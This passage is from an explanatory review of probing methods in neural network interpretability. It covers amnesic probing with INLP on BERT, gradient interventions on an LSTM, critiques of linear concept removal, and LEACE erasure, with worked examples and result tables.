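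Ravichander and colleagues then built a fully controlled artificial task. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about the c and did the task equally well. Training doesn't penalise a large network for carrying information it doesn't need, so some of it stays in the activations.

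### Removing a property

Control datasets require training a new network, so they can't show what an existing one uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a way to remove a property from the activations of a trained network, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned it into a test of use:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
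2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, which consists of the directions that don't affect the probe's scores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the result and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For a probe with a single weight vector w, the projection is

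h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

Then w · h′ = 0 for every activation, so the probe gives every word the same score. If the probe has a weight matrix W with one row per label, the projection removes the directions of all the rows at once.

Suppose that activations have two entries and that a probe for telling nouns from verbs has learned w = (1, 1).

| Word | h | w · h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
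| Plural noun | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| Singular verb | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| Plural verb | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

After the projection, singular nouns have the same vector as singular verbs, and plural nouns have the same vector as plural verbs, so no classifier can tell nouns from verbs. A classifier can still tell singular from plural, because the first entry minus the second is 2 for singular words and −2 for plural ones, as it was before. One round of projection is enough here, but real activations have hundreds of entries, and a second probe can usually find the removed property in directions that the first one didn't use.

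### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 numbers per activation, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With the word visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All columns after the first two are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
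|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| POS, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| POS, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The result for the 12 POS tags is the most convincing evidence of use. Removing 264 random directions lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the POS directions lowers it by 32. The result for phrase boundaries is evidence against use. A probe reads them with over 80% accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed.

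Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but this table barely supports that. Removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys nearly all of BERT's accuracy. When the researchers hid the word it had to predict, as in its training, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

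The results for the 12 POS tags held up when the word was hidden. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with a fall to 54.6% when random directions were removed. It fell most on function words, from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of".

Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict the damage from removing the property. The rank correlation was close to zero (p = 0.87). But this result depends on how we measure accuracy and damage. Named entities have the highest raw accuracy, although the probe beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. If we rank the six properties by that margin instead, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. It falls to 0.52 if we also subtract the damage from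 removing random directions. Six properties are too few for any of these correlations to establish whether accuracy predicts damage. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a good probing score doesn't imply use, because a single readable but unused property is enough to show this.

### Pushing activations along the probe's gradient

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had used probes to change activations and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied a two-layer LSTM language model that often chose the wrong verb form when another noun came between the subject and the verb. For example, it slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests".

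They trained probes to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They then stopped the network right after it had processed the subject, compared the probes' predictions with the correct answer, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the error E:

h ← h − η ∂E/∂h, with η = 0.5.

If the probe is a logistic regression that gives "plural" a probability of p, a gradient step to reduce its loss adds η(y − p)w to the activation, where η is the step size, w is the probe's weight vector, and y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. With a plural subject, p = 0.3 and η = 0.5, the activation moves by 0.35w. If p is already close to y, the activation hardly moves.

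The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In the example, "suggests" became the more probable verb, and the probabilities of the other words barely changed. Across the test set, the share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. The second amounts to 18 more out of 369, but the nonsense sentences are all variants of the same 41 sentences.

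The method requires the correct answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to improve a language model. But its results suggest that later steps of the network respond to the direction the probe found. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that probes can detect features the network uses.

Belinkov contrasts this with amnesic probing, which led to the conclusion that probes don't always identify such features. Both conclusions can be true, because a language model needs the subject's number to choose between "suggests" and "suggest", while BERT's last layer may no longer need phrase boundaries. Amnesic probing also showed that BERT uses some properties, such as part of speech.

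Pushing along a direction tests whether it affects the output, and removing it tests whether the network needs it. If a network stored grammatical number in two places, pushing one might change the verb, but removing one might do no harm because the other would be enough.

### Objections to removal

Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. A word's position in the sentence, for instance, correlates with its grammatical role. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label back as 32 extra numbers and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3% for the 12 POS tags and from 12.3% to 92.7% for the 45 tags, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. Full recovery would be 97% or 98%, because adding the label without removing anything improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Removing grammatical relations must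 therefore have destroyed other information too.

Another objection is that INLP removes only what a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort perfectly into male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier was 49.3% accurate, but an MLP was still 85.0% accurate. The remaining information matters little if only a linear layer follows, but a transformer block might still use it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes removing a property with the gradients of a non-linear probe instead.

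Word accuracy may also drop because the later layers receive activations unlike any they were trained on. Removing the same number of random directions only partly controls for this, because the probe's directions may account for more of the activation, in which case removing them changes it more. Each round of INLP also shortens the vectors, and with enough rounds they shrink to zero. Fewer rounds may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one well-chosen direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP did, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

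#### Slanted directions

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can learn the wrong direction even when the activation has separate entries for the property and for the network's task, and the property's entries predict the property perfectly.

Suppose a network has to tell surgeons from nurses. The first entry of its activation is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The network's classifier uses only the first entry.

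| Person | Activation | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Female nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Male surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Male nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

A probe for gender could use the second entry alone and be right every time. But many linear classifiers are trained to find the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. The second entry alone gives a margin of 1. With the slanted direction (1, 1), all four people are 1.41 from the boundary, so a probe of this kind learns that direction instead.

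Projecting this direction away sets the vectors for the female surgeon and the male nurse to (0, 0), so the network can no longer classify their professions. A researcher would wrongly take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the network used gender, which it never did. Gender can also still be read from the other two people's vectors. A second round would remove the only direction left and all the remaining information with it.

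In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that removing a property destroyed more of the information needed for the task as the correlation between the two increased, until the classifier could only guess. They extend the criticism to amnesic probing. For the 12 POS tags, BERT's recovery once it got the labels back partly answers this criticism, since the tags alone would not have restored performance if the removal had destroyed much else. But the output layer was retrained for this test, so it may have learned to use the remaining information in a new way.

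### Erasure with a formula

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the series of probes with a single calculation. It relies on a theorem about convex losses such as cross-entropy. If the activations for every label have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, and the converse also holds.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. Replacing every activation with the average for its label never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If all the averages are equal, the classifier makes the same prediction every time after the replacement, so on the original activations it can't beat a constant guess.

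LEACE makes the averages equal with

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average of the activations. W is now a whitening matrix rather than a probe's weights, and it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions in which the labels' averages differ after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

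In the table, the average activation is (0, 2) for women and (0, −2) for men. The averages differ only in the second entry, so LEACE leaves the first alone. Afterwards, both surgeons have the same vector and so do both nurses. Gender can no longer be read from the vectors, but profession still can. The mean squared change is 4, compared with 5 for setting the second entry to zero.

LEACE also removes far fewer directions than INLP. The average activations for k labels can differ in at most k − 1 directions, so LEACE needs to remove at most 11 for the 12 POS tags and 40 for the grammatical relations. INLP removed 264 and 738, respectively. With LEACE, the activations should therefore stay closer to what the later layers were trained on.

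Several of the objections still apply to LEACE. An MLP may be able to read what a linear classifier can't. If most of the surgeons were men, the average activations for women and men would differ partly because of profession, so LEACE would remove some information about profession along with gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's label.

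LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons, and some entry is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for everyone else. The entry's average is 0 for both women and men, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, but among nurses it reveals gender perfectly.

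*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can rank examples better than chance even when its average is the same for both labels. If the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 3 for one label and 0 four times for the other, both average 0, but a randomly chosen example with the second label scores higher than one with the first 75% of the time.

### Readable in the activations but absent from the answers

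A model's answers can also be worse than those of a probe on its activations. In their study of analogies, McGovern and colleagues gave each model a passage and 20 candidates in random order and asked it to rate how well each candidate matched. The table shows scores for the models' rankings and the probes' rankings, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B, probe | Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
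|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases in sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

They conclude that the small model represents rhetorical structure but can't use it when following instructions. The probe does much better than the prompted model on the sermons, but the comparison isn't equal. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had only the instructions. The probe's activations also came from the whole sermon, so they could reveal each phrase's position. The prompted model saw the candidates in random order and so lacked this clue. As described earlier, ranking by distance alone beats the probe, so much of the gap may come from information about position rather than hidden knowledge of rhetoric. The stories have no such shortcut, and there the probe did no better than the prompt.

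The grammaticality probes of Wang and colleagues, which did better than the models' own probabilities, are a better example. A probability isn't the same as an answer to a question, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hu and Levy, who found that asking direct questions about grammar can underestimate how much grammar a model has learned.

An intervention could help explain gaps like these. If pushing the activations along a probe's direction improved the model's answers, that would mean the later layers can use the information but normally don't. If the answers stayed the same, the model probably makes little use of that direction when it answers.

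### Is the best-read layer the one that matters?

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn. When the word was unmasked, a probe could predict the 12 part-of-speech tags with over 80% accuracy from any layer, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11, where word accuracy fell by 41 points. Tenney's group, by contrast, had placed parts of speech early in the network. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, with a drop of 31 points, which agrees better with the usual order.

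With the word hidden, the pattern for POS tags was different. Removing them did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although they were easy to read only in the later layers. Removing named-entity information did the most damage at layer 4. Phrase boundaries, which seemed useless at the last layer, mattered somewhat around layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use them there and carry them along afterwards, as one would expect from a residual stream.

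These results don't show exactly where BERT uses a property, because later layers can restore what an earlier one has lost. When BERT could see the word, removing the POS tags from one of the first seven layers lowered a probe's accuracy on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Removing them from a layer in the second half lowered it by 17 to 46 points. A small drop in word accuracy after an early removal may therefore mean only that the network rebuilt the information. When the word was hidden, later layers restored little of what was removed from layer 2. Probes on those layers reached only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common tag.

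*LEACE* proposes a way around this called concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in sequence, so that no later layer can restore it and pass it on in a linearly readable form. Scrubbing can test whether the network as a whole needs a property, but it can't identify which layer needs it.

Other interventions also give little reason to think that the layer where a probe scores best is the one the network relies on most. According to Belinkov, a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues randomised the weights of individual layers before further training, and the features that mattered for learning a task were not those with the highest probing scores. Giulianelli and colleagues' probes did best on the second layer of their LSTM, but the researchers changed both layers at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one. Whisper's decoder needed the encoder's last two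 layers, not the middle ones where phones are usually easiest for a probe to read.

The layer where the probe is most accurate is a reasonable place to start an intervention, but researchers should test the other layers too. The layers that mattered in BERT-base may not be the ones that matter in current models, and even within BERT they changed when the researchers hid a single word.
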